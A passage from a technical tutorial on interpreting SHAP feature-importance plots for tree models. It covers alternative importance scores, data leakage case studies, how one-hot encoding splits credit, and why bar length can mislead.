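| Mean squared SHAP value | The same, with more weight on large movements | 500, 500 | 500, 725 |
| Gain | How much the splits on the feature reduced the training error | 400, 800 | 800, 625 |
| Permutation importance | How much the error grows after shuffling the feature | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,600, 2,050 |
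| Shapley share of $R^2$ | How much of the model's fit to the outcomes the feature accounts for | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.58 |

Squaring the SHAP values instead of dropping their signs gives more weight to rare, large effects. In the blood test example, the mean squares are 24.75 for the blood test and 1 for the cough, although their bars were equal. Because the two effects are unrelated and add up, the mean squares sum to the variance of the predictions. The blood test therefore accounts for 96% of the variance but half of the total bar length. Which figure matters depends on whether the checker cares about the typical patient or about the patients whose scores stand out.

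When features interact, the mean squares no longer add up to the variance. In the original tree they add up to 1,000, but the variance of the predictions is 1,200. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes Shapley effects, which avoid this problem by applying Shapley's rule to the variance that each set of features explains. In the original tree, whichever feature comes first explains 400 and the second adds 800, so each gets 600 on average. Learning another feature never reduces the explained variance, so no contribution is negative. An ordinary SHAP value averages positive and negative changes, which can cancel.

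Gain measures how much a feature reduces error during training, and its drop for Cough from 800 to 625 is the inconsistency that the previous section explained. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature raises the finished model's error, preferably on rows the model has not seen. Its numbers are large because shuffling gives the model wrong values, which it uses as if they were correct, instead of only withholding the feature. In the original model, shuffling Fever gives half of the patients the wrong fever status and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1,600. Predicting 20 for everyone, without using either symptom, would give an error of only 1,200.

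The two methods that use Shapley's rule to divide up accuracy differ in scope. SAGE, the method of Covert and colleagues, works with any type of model and estimates the shares by sampling. The qshap package of Jiang and colleagues calculates the shares exactly, without sampling or retraining, for boosted trees and squared error. It uses the formula

$$\phi_j^{R^2}=\frac{1}{Q_\emptyset}\sum_{i}\bigl(2y_iT_{1,ij}-T_{2,ij}\bigr)$$

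Here $y_i$ is the actual outcome in row $i$, $T_{1,ij}$ is the ordinary SHAP value, and $T_{2,ij}$ is the SHAP value calculated for the squared prediction instead of the prediction. $Q_\emptyset$ is the total squared error from predicting the average outcome for every row.

Unlike the bars, these shares depend on the actual outcomes. Suppose the patients with neither symptom actually score 80 and everyone else scores 0. The original tree's bars stay at 20 and 20, but its $R^2$ falls from 1 to −1.67, which is worse than always predicting the mean, and each symptom gets a share of −0.83.

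Jiang and colleagues demonstrate qshap on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts. Their small XGBoost model has an $R^2$ of 0.765, of which median income accounts for 0.466 and proximity to the ocean for 0.115. They calculated these shares on the training rows, so the figures describe how well the model fits the data used to build it.

Comparing SHAP scores with shuffling scores can separate two situations that look the same in a SHAP chart. If a feature has a long SHAP bar but shuffling it on new patients barely changes the error, the model uses the feature but gains little accuracy from it. If both scores are high, the model's accuracy depends on the feature, and the checker then needs to find out whether that accuracy is genuine.

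### What to check when one bar dominates

A long bar is not always a sign of a problem. Age, for example, has the longest bar in the mortality model, as expected. A checker should look for the reason a feature ranks so high, which usually lies in how people collected and prepared the data, and the most urgent possibility to check is leakage.

*AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) documents such a case in the first release of its dataset for monitoring water quality. The release combined 23,688 real sensor readings with an equal number of synthetic rows, and every row was labelled "Very Good", "Good" or "Poor". A random forest with 200 trees and 28 inputs classified 99.76% of the test rows correctly.

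The team then calculated mean absolute SHAP values over 9,476 test rows and all three classes. Air temperature came first at 0.1159, meaning it moved the predicted probability of a class by almost 12 percentage points on average. But the thermometer hung above the water, in the air of an indoor test station. Total dissolved solids, a measure of the salts and other substances in the water, came second at 0.0850. Air temperature, air humidity, gas in the air and altered copies of these columns made up about 67% of the total bar length. The four columns for chlorine and turbidity, which a chemist would expect to matter, made up 0.3%.

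This happened because a program had produced the labels by applying thresholds to eight columns, including the three that describe the air, and all eight were also inputs to the model. To enlarge the dataset, the team had created the other 20 inputs by copying four of these columns and rescaling, shuffling or adding noise to the copies. The forest had reconstructed the labelling rule. Even a single decision tree given only the eight original columns predicted the label with 99.47% accuracy.

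The plot was useful here because its ranking made no sense for water. Every input was either part of the labelling rule or a copy of a column that was, so any ranking would have ranked leaked inputs. If chlorine and dissolved solids had ranked highest, the same leakage would have looked like a plausible chemical result.

The dataset had a second fault, which could not be seen from the bars. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so neighbouring rows are almost identical, and a random split puts near-copies of the test rows into the training data. On a later release, using only the real rows and the eight original columns, Neji and colleagues compared a random split with training on the earlier readings and testing on the later ones. They used the macro-F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the members of each class without false alarms, averaged over the classes (a perfect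 model scores 1). It fell from 0.976 with the random split to 0.341 with the split by time. This drop comes from the change in the test rows, not from removing the features with the longest bars.

#### Duplicated columns

Duplicate features are the next thing to look for, because they make the length of any single bar hard to interpret. Five of the nine highest-ranked features in the water model were copies of air temperature or dissolved solids. When Neji and colleagues deleted all 20 copies and retrained the forest, the interventional bar for air temperature grew from 0.105 to 0.193, while the macro-F1 score fell only from 0.997 to 0.987. The ranking also changed in a run on the real rows alone, where a rescaled copy of the temperature came first and the original column third. The combined share of temperature and its copies was similar under both SHAP methods, at 50.1% with path-dependent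 SHAP and 51.8% with interventional SHAP.

In that forest, importance was spread across the copies. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a single boosted model can instead concentrate the importance of a correlated group on a few of its members, typically those that the early splits happened to use. Two boosted models with similar errors can therefore rank features quite differently. A checker who sees one dominant bar should list the columns that correlate strongly with that feature before deciding that it is special.

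#### When a column gets its values

In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,121 children in an Indian hospital to predict which of four respiratory diagnoses, including wheeze, each child had. In the SHAP values of a random forest, a free-text field with the findings of the chest examination was unusually important. The team read the entries and found that they leaked the diagnosis through phrases such as "wheeze present", even though the procedure included masking the names of the diagnoses in the text. They removed the field, and the final random forest reached an accuracy of 85.8% on children it had not seen. They do not report the accuracy with the field included, so the leak's effect on accuracy is unknown.

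Whether this field is a leak depends on when a hospital would use the model. A nurse who runs it when the child arrives doesn't have the examination findings yet. A doctor who runs it after listening to the child's chest could reasonably want the model to use those findings, although it would then add little to what the doctor already knows.

A leaked column can also look medically sensible, in which case a plot may reassure the person checking the model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten types of model to identify people who had ever had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. Two of the 39 inputs were a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, which the team classed as consequences of a heart attack diagnosis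 rather than warnings of one. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it. Removing the two columns lowered AUROC by about 0.05 in every model, from roughly 0.89 to 0.84.

A cardiologist would probably find angina at the top of a SHAP chart for heart attacks reasonable, even if that column leaked the outcome. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found such columns by sorting all the inputs by leakage risk before they fitted any model. This is safer than relying on a chart because it doesn't depend on the leak looking strange.

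#### Coding errors

A feature can also dominate because of a coding error. Suppose a hospital's software stores a missing blood-oxygen reading as 0, and nurses mostly skip the measurement for patients who are obviously well. A model trained on these records will learn that an oxygen level of 0 means low risk. The bar for oxygen will be long, which will look reasonable because oxygen matters in respiratory disease. But the beeswarm will show a dense clump of deep blue dots, the lowest oxygen values, on the low-risk side, where no doctor would expect them. A histogram of the raw column would confirm the error.

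If the error arises after training, even the beeswarm may not reveal it, because the fitted model responds to the column as before. Lundberg and colleagues tested this with a model of how long hospital procedures take, trained on one year of data and run on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error. They then used TreeSHAP to divide the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. When they plotted each feature's share over time, the share for room 6 changed visibly at the moment of the swap. The same kind of plot for general anaesthesia had a spike they had not planned, which they traced to a previously unnoticed, temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records.

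## How one-hot encoding splits one variable over several bars

A global SHAP plot gives one bar to each input column, but many variables reach the model as several columns. Most tree software compares numbers with thresholds and can't use a value such as "ambulance" directly, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical variable with one 0/1 indicator column for each category. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census records with 12 input variables, which became 106 columns after encoding. If SHAP explained those columns, occupation alone would get 15 bars.

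### What a tree does with an indicator column

A split on an indicator column separates one category from all the others. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient arrives by ambulance, on referral from a general practitioner (GP), or as a walk-in. A split on the ambulance column sends ambulance patients down one branch and everyone else down the other. To treat all three groups differently, the tree must split the remaining patients again on another indicator. With 15 occupations, separating seven well-paid ones from the other eight can take seven splits in a row. The credit for one variable is therefore spread over many columns.

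A variable's indicator columns always add up to 1, so any one of them can be worked out from the rest, and analysts often leave one out. Some call this dummy encoding. If they keep every column, one is redundant. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smoking variable with the columns smoker=yes and smoker=no. An explanation of a non-smoker's low cancer risk may credit both columns or mainly one of them, although both record the same fact.

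### One variable, two modest bars

Suppose that ambulance patients, walk-ins and GP referrals are equally common. The model adds 3 points to the score of ambulance patients, subtracts 3 from the score of walk-ins, and leaves the score of GP referrals unchanged. It has two indicators, Ambulance and Walk-in, and GP referrals have 0 in both columns. If every tree in the model has a single split, the model adds up the two effects. The interventional SHAP value of Ambulance is then 3 × (the patient's value − 1/3), where 1/3 is the column's average, and the SHAP value of Walk-in is −3 × (the patient's value − 1/3).

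| Patient arrived | Effect on the score | SHAP value of Ambulance | SHAP value of Walk-in | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By ambulance | +3 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| From a GP | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| As a walk-in | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | | **1.33** | **1.33** | **2.00** |

Each arrival indicator has a bar of 1.33. If body temperature has a bar of 1.5, it ranks first in the plot, even though the way patients arrive moves the score by 2 points on average. The ranking is wrong because it compares one whole variable with parts of another.

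The correct bar for the arrival variable comes from adding the two indicators' signed SHAP values in each row, then averaging the absolute values of those sums. This gives the last column of the table and a bar of 2.0. Adding the two indicators' bars instead gives 2.67. For a GP patient, the values −1 and +1 cancel in the prediction, but adding the bars counts them as 2 points. With the bar at 2.67, a numeric feature with a bar of 2.3 would wrongly rank below the arrival variable.

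The indicators' bars also depend on which category has no column. Suppose the analyst had left out the walk-in column and kept Ambulance and GP. To make the same predictions, the model would start from −3 and add 6 for ambulance patients and 3 for GP patients. The bars would be 2.67 for Ambulance and 1.33 for GP, so Ambulance alone would have a longer bar than the whole variable, for which the signed sum would still give 2.0.

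The bars get shorter as the number of categories grows. For example, a variable might have ten equally common categories, of which five add 3 points to the prediction and five subtract 3. As a single input, the variable has a bar of 3. If the model instead has one indicator for each category, each indicator has a bar of 0.54, and a plot that shows only the leading features could leave the variable out.

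Two models with the same columns and the same predictions for every patient can still have different bars. A single tree could replace the one-split trees by first splitting on Ambulance, giving those patients +3, and then splitting the rest on Walk-in. Under interventional SHAP, its bars are 1.67 for Ambulance and 1.00 for Walk-in. Interventional SHAP fills in unknown columns independently of the known ones, so it sometimes creates a patient who both arrived by ambulance and walked in. The single tree gives this patient +3 because it splits on Ambulance first, while the one-split trees together give 0. The models differ only on such impossible patients, but this changes how SHAP divides the credit between the indicators. The signed sum is 2.0 for both models.

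### When the signed sum fails

The signed sum was exact in these examples because the effect of arriving in a certain way did not depend on anything else about the patient. Now consider a model that predicts 1 for patients who have a fever and came from a GP, and 0 for everyone else. If $X$ stands for fever, $A$ for Ambulance and $B$ for Walk-in, the model is

$$f=X(1-A)(1-B)$$

A tree that splits on Ambulance, then Walk-in, then Fever computes exactly this function. Half of the patients in each arrival group have a fever, so the base value is 1/6.

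For a patient with a fever who came by ambulance, the prediction is 0, so the SHAP values must add up to −1/6. The table lists the interventional credits for all six orders in which the three columns can become known.

| Order | Ambulance | Walk-in | Both indicators | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, Ambulance, Walk-in | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | +1/6 |
| Fever, Walk-in, Ambulance | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/6 |
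| Ambulance, Walk-in, Fever | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Walk-in, Ambulance, Fever | −1/3 | +1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Ambulance, Fever, Walk-in | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Walk-in, Fever, Ambulance | −2/3 | +1/6 | −1/2 | +1/3 |
| Average of all six | −7/18 | +1/9 | **−5/18** | +1/9 |
| Average of the first four | −3/8 | +1/8 | **−1/4** | +1/12 |

The signed SHAP values of the two indicators sum to −5/18, or about −0.28. If we treat the arrival variable as a single player, both of its columns become known at once, so fever can't come between them. That leaves the first four orders, and the variable's average contribution over them is −1/4. This grouped SHAP value equals the one the variable would have had without encoding. Fever's value also changes, from 1/9 to 1/12, so splitting one variable into indicators can distort the bars of other features.

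Multiplying out the formula shows where the difference comes from:

$$f=X-XA-XB+XAB$$

The last term is an interaction between two indicators of the same variable and another feature. It is 0 for every real patient, since none has both $A=1$ and $B=1$. It matters only when interventional SHAP creates a patient who belongs to two categories, for instance by combining our patient's 1 for Ambulance with a background patient's 1 for Walk-in. With separate indicators, this term contributes a total of −1/36 to the two columns and +1/36 to Fever. With a grouped variable, it contributes 0 to both the variable and Fever. A model that computed $X(1-A-B)$ would make the same prediction for every real patient, and its signed sum would be exactly −1/4.

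Under interventional SHAP, the signed sum is exact unless the model contains an interaction between at least two indicators of one variable and another variable. A tree can contain such an interaction only if one of its paths splits on at least two indicators of the same variable and on another variable, so trees with at most two splits on any path can't contain one.

In the global plot for this model, Fever has the longest bar, at 0.185, and the two indicators follow at 0.167 each. The signed sum gives the arrival variable a bar of 0.222, which puts it ahead of Fever and matches its grouped bar. The signed sum is 1/36 too far from zero for ambulance patients with a fever and 1/36 too close for those without, so the errors happen to cancel in the average. They won't cancel exactly in general. Here, the signed sum corrects the ranking, which was the larger error, but leaves a small error in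 the individual rows. Adding the two indicator bars would give 0.333, which is 50% more than the correct length.

### Results for conditional SHAP

Amoukou and colleagues studied the same problem for conditional SHAP, which fills in unknown features according to what the known ones imply. They prove that the SHAP value of all the indicators, taken as one player, equals the value of the original variable. Their argument is that knowing every indicator is the same as knowing the category, so the expected prediction is the same in both cases. For a model with a categorical variable $Z$ and one other feature $X$, both calculations give

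$$\phi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl(E[f\mid Z=z]-E[f]\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(f(x,z)-E[f\mid X=x]\bigr)$$

The other feature also gets its correct value, but only if the indicators count as one player. Treating them as separate players adds partial states of knowledge, such as knowing only that the patient did not come by ambulance, and the sum of their values may not be correct.

Conditional SHAP never uses impossible patients, but the signed sum can still differ from the grouped value because indicators of the same variable carry information about each other. For example, knowing that a patient is not a walk-in makes arrival by ambulance more likely. In the fever example, the signed sum under conditional SHAP is −19/72 (about −0.26), while the grouped value is again −0.25. Rewriting the model as $X(1-A-B)$ doesn't help this time, because conditional values depend only on the predictions for real patients.

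Amoukou and colleagues measured how large the error can become in a simulation with three numeric features and a variable with three categories. The numeric features have coefficients of 1, 3 and 5 in one category, −5, −10 and −8 in another, and 6, 1 and 0 in the last. They describe the model as linear, but it has interactions because the effect of each numeric feature depends on the category. For one row, the summed SHAP value of the categorical variable had a different sign depending on whether they kept all the indicator columns or dropped one. The sign also often differed from that of the true value. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new rows, and much larger with a dropped column.

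An earlier version of the work, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), varied one numeric feature over 100 rows and found that the size of the error from summing the one-hot columns' SHAP values changed unevenly. An analyst could not easily guess for which rows the sum is accurate.

This simulation is a hard case because the coefficients change so strongly between categories. A test on census data is closer to ordinary use. Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on marital status, type of employer, race and education, then compared summing with grouping on 5,000 randomly chosen people. The two methods ranked the variables differently in 10% of cases, though they note that this share depends on the data. For one married local-government employee with very little schooling, education looked important when they summed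 the indicators and unimportant when they grouped them.

### Why some documentation finds no difference

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, which covers interventional SHAP, calls adding up the indicators' Shapley values "a common misconception". But according to the documentation for Alibi, Seldon's explanation library, users can group the indicators, sum their SHAP values, or explain the model together with its encoding step, and all three give the same results.

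Both can be right, because Seldon's example is a logistic regression explained in log-odds, where the model is a weighted sum of its columns with no interactions. The interventional SHAP value of a column is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The grouped value of several columns is the sum of these terms, so summing and grouping give the same result. The two can differ under conditional SHAP if other features are correlated with the categorical variable, and in tree ensembles with the interactions described above.

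The calculation in the documentation also supports only part of the statement before it, because it compares grouping with explaining the whole pipeline and leaves out summing. It uses 26 people from a census dataset and 100 background rows. Both methods ranked the 12 variables in the same order, with marital status first, and gave nearly identical values.

In *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features* ("OHE" is one-hot encoding), a contributor to the Alibi library's public issue tracker argues that the option to sum SHAP values over one-hot columns is incorrect and suggests removing it. The entry concerns KernelSHAP, which works with any model by sampling sets of known features. With more samples, the values computed for the columns as a group converge to the true SHAP values of the original variable, but the sums do not. The contributor guesses that the option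 came from TreeSHAP, where users had no better choice.

### Treating the indicators as one player

Interventional TreeSHAP needs only a small change to group columns. It compares the patient with one background row at a time and records which columns on the path to each leaf take their values from the patient and which from the background row. Laberge and Pequignot's version, Partition-TreeSHAP, records this for variables instead of columns.

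The patient with a fever who came by ambulance can also be compared with a background patient who walked in without a fever. The only leaf with a nonzero value requires a fever, a 0 for Ambulance and a 0 for Walk-in. The first patient has the fever and the 0 for Walk-in, and the background patient has the 0 for Ambulance. Ordinary TreeSHAP allows values from the two patients to be combined this way, and it credits Fever and Walk-in with 1/6 each and Ambulance with −1/3. Partition-TreeSHAP takes both arrival columns from the same patient, so no combination reaches the leaf and it contributes nothing.

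The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and its running time grows at the same rate. The method also works for other encodings that turn a category into several numbers, such as the vectors some neural networks learn. Laberge and Pequignot published a C++ implementation that can be called from Python, but they wrote it for teaching and did not try to match the SHAP library's speed.

Owen values show both how important the variable is and which category is responsible. They average over the orders in which the columns of each group stay together, which are the first four rows of the table of orders. In that example, Ambulance gets −3/8 and Walk-in +1/8, which add up to the grouped value of −1/4. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that, under interventional SHAP, the Owen values of a variable's indicators always add up to the SHAP value of the variable before encoding.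 Unlike ordinary SHAP values, they can therefore be summed within each row of data. Their bars still shouldn't be summed, because positive and negative values have to cancel before absolute values are taken.

The same paper gives a fast way to calculate Owen values for models from the boosting package CatBoost, whose trees use the same split at every node of a level. The program calculates the values for every leaf in advance and then looks them up. For a model of particle-physics data, the preparation took about a minute on 16 processor cores, and the lookup took less than a tenth of a second. The code is proprietary, and the groups in this test were sets of related numeric features, not indicators.

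Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation with baseline shapley value for feature groups on tree models*, calculate the value of a single group by comparing a row with one chosen baseline row. Their algorithm's running time grows with the number of leaves times the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. But it treats only one group at a time as a player, so if a model has several one-hot encoded variables, the others stay split into separate columns, which can affect the result. The values of different groups come from different games and need not add up to the prediction minus the base value. Partition-TreeSHAP and Owen values avoid this because they group all the variables at once.

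### Keeping the variable in one column

Another solution is to avoid indicator columns. Some boosting packages can split directly on a categorical variable, sending any set of categories down one branch. XGBoost does this when the user sets `enable_categorical=True`. In the fever example, the tree could separate GP referrals from everyone else in one step and then split on Fever. The arrival variable would be a single column, and its SHAP value would be −1/4 without any grouping.

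However, a tree with native categorical splits is a different model, and its predictions may differ. Native splits are therefore a good choice at the start of a project, but they don't help explain an existing model that uses indicators. To check such a model, an analyst needs to use one of the grouping methods or explain the whole pipeline, treating the encoding step and the model as one function of the original variables.

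Patel explained the census forest in this way, so KernelSHAP worked with 12 variables instead of the 106 columns. The program fills in the occupation as a whole, so it never creates a person with two occupations. It can still create unlikely combinations of different variables, such as a very young widow. To save time, analysts sometimes replace the background rows with a few averages. If the categories are stored as numbers, an average may fall between two of them, and the encoder then turns it into a row of zeros, which represents a person with no occupation. Patel used 40 real rows instead.

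KernelSHAP is slower because it doesn't use the structure of the trees. Patel's explanations took about 2.5 seconds each, so a global plot of 10,000 people would take almost seven hours. A sample of a few hundred people may be enough for a global ranking, but because KernelSHAP relies on sampling, an analyst should run it again to check that the order stays the same.

#### What the SHAP library supports

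Laberge and Pequignot noted in 2022 that the SHAP library's tree algorithm could not group indicators. SHAP's release notes from October 2023 to May 2026 list no such option. Version 0.48.0, released in June 2025, added `CoalitionExplainer`, which can explain groups of features, including groups nested within larger groups. It uses Winter values, an extension of Owen values, and works with any model, but it is slower than TreeSHAP.

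Version 0.49.0, from October 2025, added support for native categorical splits to the library's own tree code. As of version 0.52.0, the GPU explainer still raises an error for XGBoost models that use them.

The signed sum remains the practical choice for many users of `TreeExplainer` because it takes one line of code per variable and needs no new model. If the trees are deep and two variables have bars of similar length, their order is worth checking with one of the grouping methods on a sample of rows.

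A grouped variable is also harder to draw in a beeswarm plot, because arrival by ambulance is neither higher nor lower than a GP referral. A dependence plot with one strip of dots per category is clearer. The SHAP library calls its dependence plot a scatter plot, and has supported categories in it since version 0.47.0.

### When the analyst changes the categories

Grouping gives the right bar for the model's categories, but the analyst chose those categories. Hwang and colleagues tested how much this choice matters, using the race variable in US census survey data from Virginia. Their XGBoost models predicted whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They started with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other), then kept one, merged the other three, trained a new model on the changed data, and compared the importance of race. For each person, they added up the SHAP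 values of all the race indicators.

When Hwang and colleagues reduced race to one category versus everyone else, its average SHAP value was lower than in the original model, whichever category they kept. When they compared White people with everyone else, the average fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. When they compared Asian people with everyone else, both figures fell clearly. But among the few people for whom race still came first in that model, its average value was higher than before. The researchers also report that putting White people into one category with either Black or Asian people can bring the importance of race close to zero.

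In the hospital example, ambulance patients have an effect of +3, walk-ins −3 and GP referrals 0. If an analyst merges ambulance patients and walk-ins into one category and retrains the model, it can learn only their average effect, which is 0, so the bar for arrival drops from 2 to 0. If the analyst merges ambulance patients with GP referrals instead, the model learns +1.5 for the merged category and −3 for walk-ins, and the bar stays at 2.

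The shorter bar correctly shows that the new model uses the column less. But it doesn't show that race has little to do with income. The new model's predictions may also still differ between people of different races, because other columns may act as proxies for the distinction that the race column no longer makes. Anyone who sees a short bar for race should therefore check which categories the model received before drawing conclusions. Hwang and colleagues summed the indicators of models that may contain the interactions for which the sum is inexact, so the large changes in their results are more trustworthy than the small ones.

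They also divided age into intervals, such as five or ten, and trained new models. With more intervals, age became more important on average, which makes sense because the model could distinguish more ages. For some people, the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places. The dataset has only eight variables, so they must have ranked the indicator columns separately. Patel also grouped ages into ranges but ranked 12 whole variables, and the order hardly changed. The median rank correlation with the original order was above 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. Patel used different data and did not retrain the model, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a feature can move many places in a ranking of indicator columns without moving past many variables.

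## How far a bar supports the claim that the model relies on a feature

The length of a feature's bar doesn't reliably show whether the model relies on that feature. A feature that determines every score can have a bar of length zero, and a column of meaningless numbers can have one of the longest bars. Readers nonetheless tend to conclude that the model relies on the features with long bars and that the features with short bars don't matter. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists examples from scientific journals, including a study of wastewater treatment that used the bars to pick 4 of 32 features for closer analysis.

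### A zero bar for a feature that determines every score

Suppose a hospital records temperature and pulse as low, normal or high, and every patient has exactly one abnormal reading. The four possible kinds of patient are equally common. The table gives the model's score for each combination, with brackets around those that never occur.

| | Pulse low | Pulse normal | Pulse high |
|---|---|---|---|
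| Temperature low | (35) | 15 | (35) |
| Temperature normal | 20 | (20) | 20 |
| Temperature high | (5) | 25 | (5) |

For real patients, temperature alone determines the score, which is 15, 20 or 25. Pulse adds nothing once we know the temperature. The base value is 20.

For a patient with a high temperature and a score of 25, interventional SHAP averages two credits for temperature. If only the temperature is known, it fills in the pulse from the other patients, half of whom have a normal pulse. The expected score is then (25 + 5)/2 = 15, so temperature gets −5 for lowering it from 20. If the pulse is already known, temperature raises the expected score from 20 to 25 and gets +5. The average is 0. Patients with a low temperature have the same two credits in reverse order, and for everyone else each step is 0.

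Temperature therefore has a bar of 0. Pulse has a SHAP value of +5 or −5 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, so its bar is 2.5. The scores in brackets make the plot rank the two features in the wrong order. Conditional SHAP, which averages only over patients who exist, gives temperature a bar of 2.5 and pulse a bar of 0.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own example is a function of two continuous features whose values lie on a ring. The function depends on both features, but the first feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the ring. They found the function with linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints and works here because each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the function's values. They required the first feature's SHAP values to be 0 on the ring and maximized the difference in the function between two points on the ring that share the same value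 of the second feature.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. A single tree trained on the patients above could not predict 5 or 35, because each leaf predicts the average outcome of the patients who reached it, and those outcomes all lie between 15 and 25. Boosted models add up many trees and can predict values outside that range, but training does not favour scores that cancel. Partial cancellation is more plausible. If features are strongly correlated, the model's behaviour on unrealistic rows may shorten a bar without removing it.

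### Shuffling the columns before averaging

The solution is to look at the unrealistic rows too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all combinations of values that the features take separately. For the hospital, this means all nine cells of the table instead of four. They prove that a feature's interventional SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on the feature there. In the hospital example, the dependence on temperature is visible only in rows that the plot left out. The SHAP value of temperature is −10 for the impossible patients with a high temperature and an abnormal pulse, and +10 for those with a low temperature and an abnormal pulse.

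In practice, an analyst shuffles each column separately, which breaks the links between features but keeps each feature's values, then uses the shuffled table both as the background data and as the rows to explain. The SHAP software needs no changes. In the example, the bar for temperature rises from 0 to 2.5 and equals the bar for pulse. The ranking is still wrong, but an analyst would no longer discard temperature.

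Real bars are rarely exactly 0, so the authors also prove a result for small ones. Suppose a model has $d$ features, its output lies between 0 and 1, and a feature's bar on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$E\bigl[(f(X^*)-g(X^*))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon$$

where $X^*$ is a shuffled row. With 10 features and a bar of 0.0001, the mean squared difference is below 0.01, so the two functions typically differ by less than 0.1. With a bar of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is useless because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that anyway. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the bar is tiny or the model has few features. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error.

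The bound is an average over shuffled rows. When features are highly correlated, realistic patients may make up only a small share of those rows, and $g$ could be less accurate for them. The result also applies only to the fitted function, not to a newly trained model. The paper says that better methods exist for eliminating features. Its result is for people who already use SHAP bars to do this.

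### Long bars for noise

SHAP values are calculated without using the actual outcomes, so a feature can have a bar even if the model has used it only to memorise noise. Suppose each patient's outcome is a coin flip, and a fully grown tree uses only registration number. Each training patient ends up alone in a leaf, so the tree predicts their outcome perfectly, as 0 or 1. Each prediction is 0.5 away from the base value of 0.5, so registration number has a bar of 0.5.

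For a new patient, the tree predicts the outcome of someone with a nearby number, which is right half of the time. The mean squared error is 0.5, twice what the hospital would get by predicting 50% for everyone. The bar is still about 0.5 on new patients, because the tree's predictions depend on their numbers in the same way. Shuffling the number column on new patients would reveal the problem, because the error would stay at 0.5.

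Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, found the same thing with real data. A random forest predicted who survived the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value and ticket class the fourth. After Loecher shuffled the IDs, their SHAP values were spread about as widely as before.

Columns like this score high because they have many distinct values. The training algorithm can try a threshold between any two of them, and some of these splits will fit the training outcomes by luck. Loecher measured the effect using simulated data with 2,000 rows and 50 features, which had between 2 and 51 distinct values. The outcome depended on 5 features, all with few values, and the other 45 were noise. Loecher trained forests of 100 deep trees and calculated how often each importance score ranked a relevant feature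 above a noise feature. Random ranking would give 0.5. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

| Importance score | Chance of ranking a relevant feature above noise |
|---|---|
| Gain | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.66 |
| The same, using only rows that a tree was not trained on | 0.73 |
| Loecher's corrected SHAP value | 0.89 |

SHAP is far better than gain, which nearly always ranks the noise higher, but it is still wrong in about a third of the comparisons. Using held-out rows helps only a little, for the reason given in the coin-flip example.

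The corrected version uses two forests, each trained on half of the data, and compares their SHAP values for the same patients. If a feature is informative, both forests learn a similar effect and the values match. If it is noise, each forest fits chance patterns in its own half, so the values are unrelated. In a test with one informative feature and four noise features, one forest's values explained 91% of the variation in the other's for the informative feature, and at most 5% for the others. Loecher fits a line through the pairs of values and multiplies each feature's SHAP values by the slope, which shrinks the values of noise features towards 0. In practice a single forest is enough, because each of its trees leaves out some rows.

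Boosted trees have the same problem. Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, trained XGBoost models on simulated data with 5 relevant features and 45 noise features, and on a harder dataset derived from the fruit-fly genome. Noise features generally had positive scores when the scores were calculated on training rows. Sun's alternative multiplies each tree's SHAP values by the errors the tree was fitted to correct, and adds up the products over rows held back from training. A feature scores well only if it moves predictions towards the outcomes, and noise features consistently scored negative. This score was the best at separating relevant features from noise in three of the four tasks, and the results for the fourth were too uncertain to show which score was best.

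Loecher points out that a noise feature's long bar is a bias only for someone who wants to learn which features matter for the real outcome. The bar accurately describes the forest, which does split on passenger IDs. The uncorrected bar is therefore better for checking whether a model responds to something it shouldn't, while a corrected score is better for finding risk factors.

### The objection from formal explainability

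Some researchers in formal explainability, which derives explanations from a model by logical proof, reject SHAP values even as a description of the model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They show that a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

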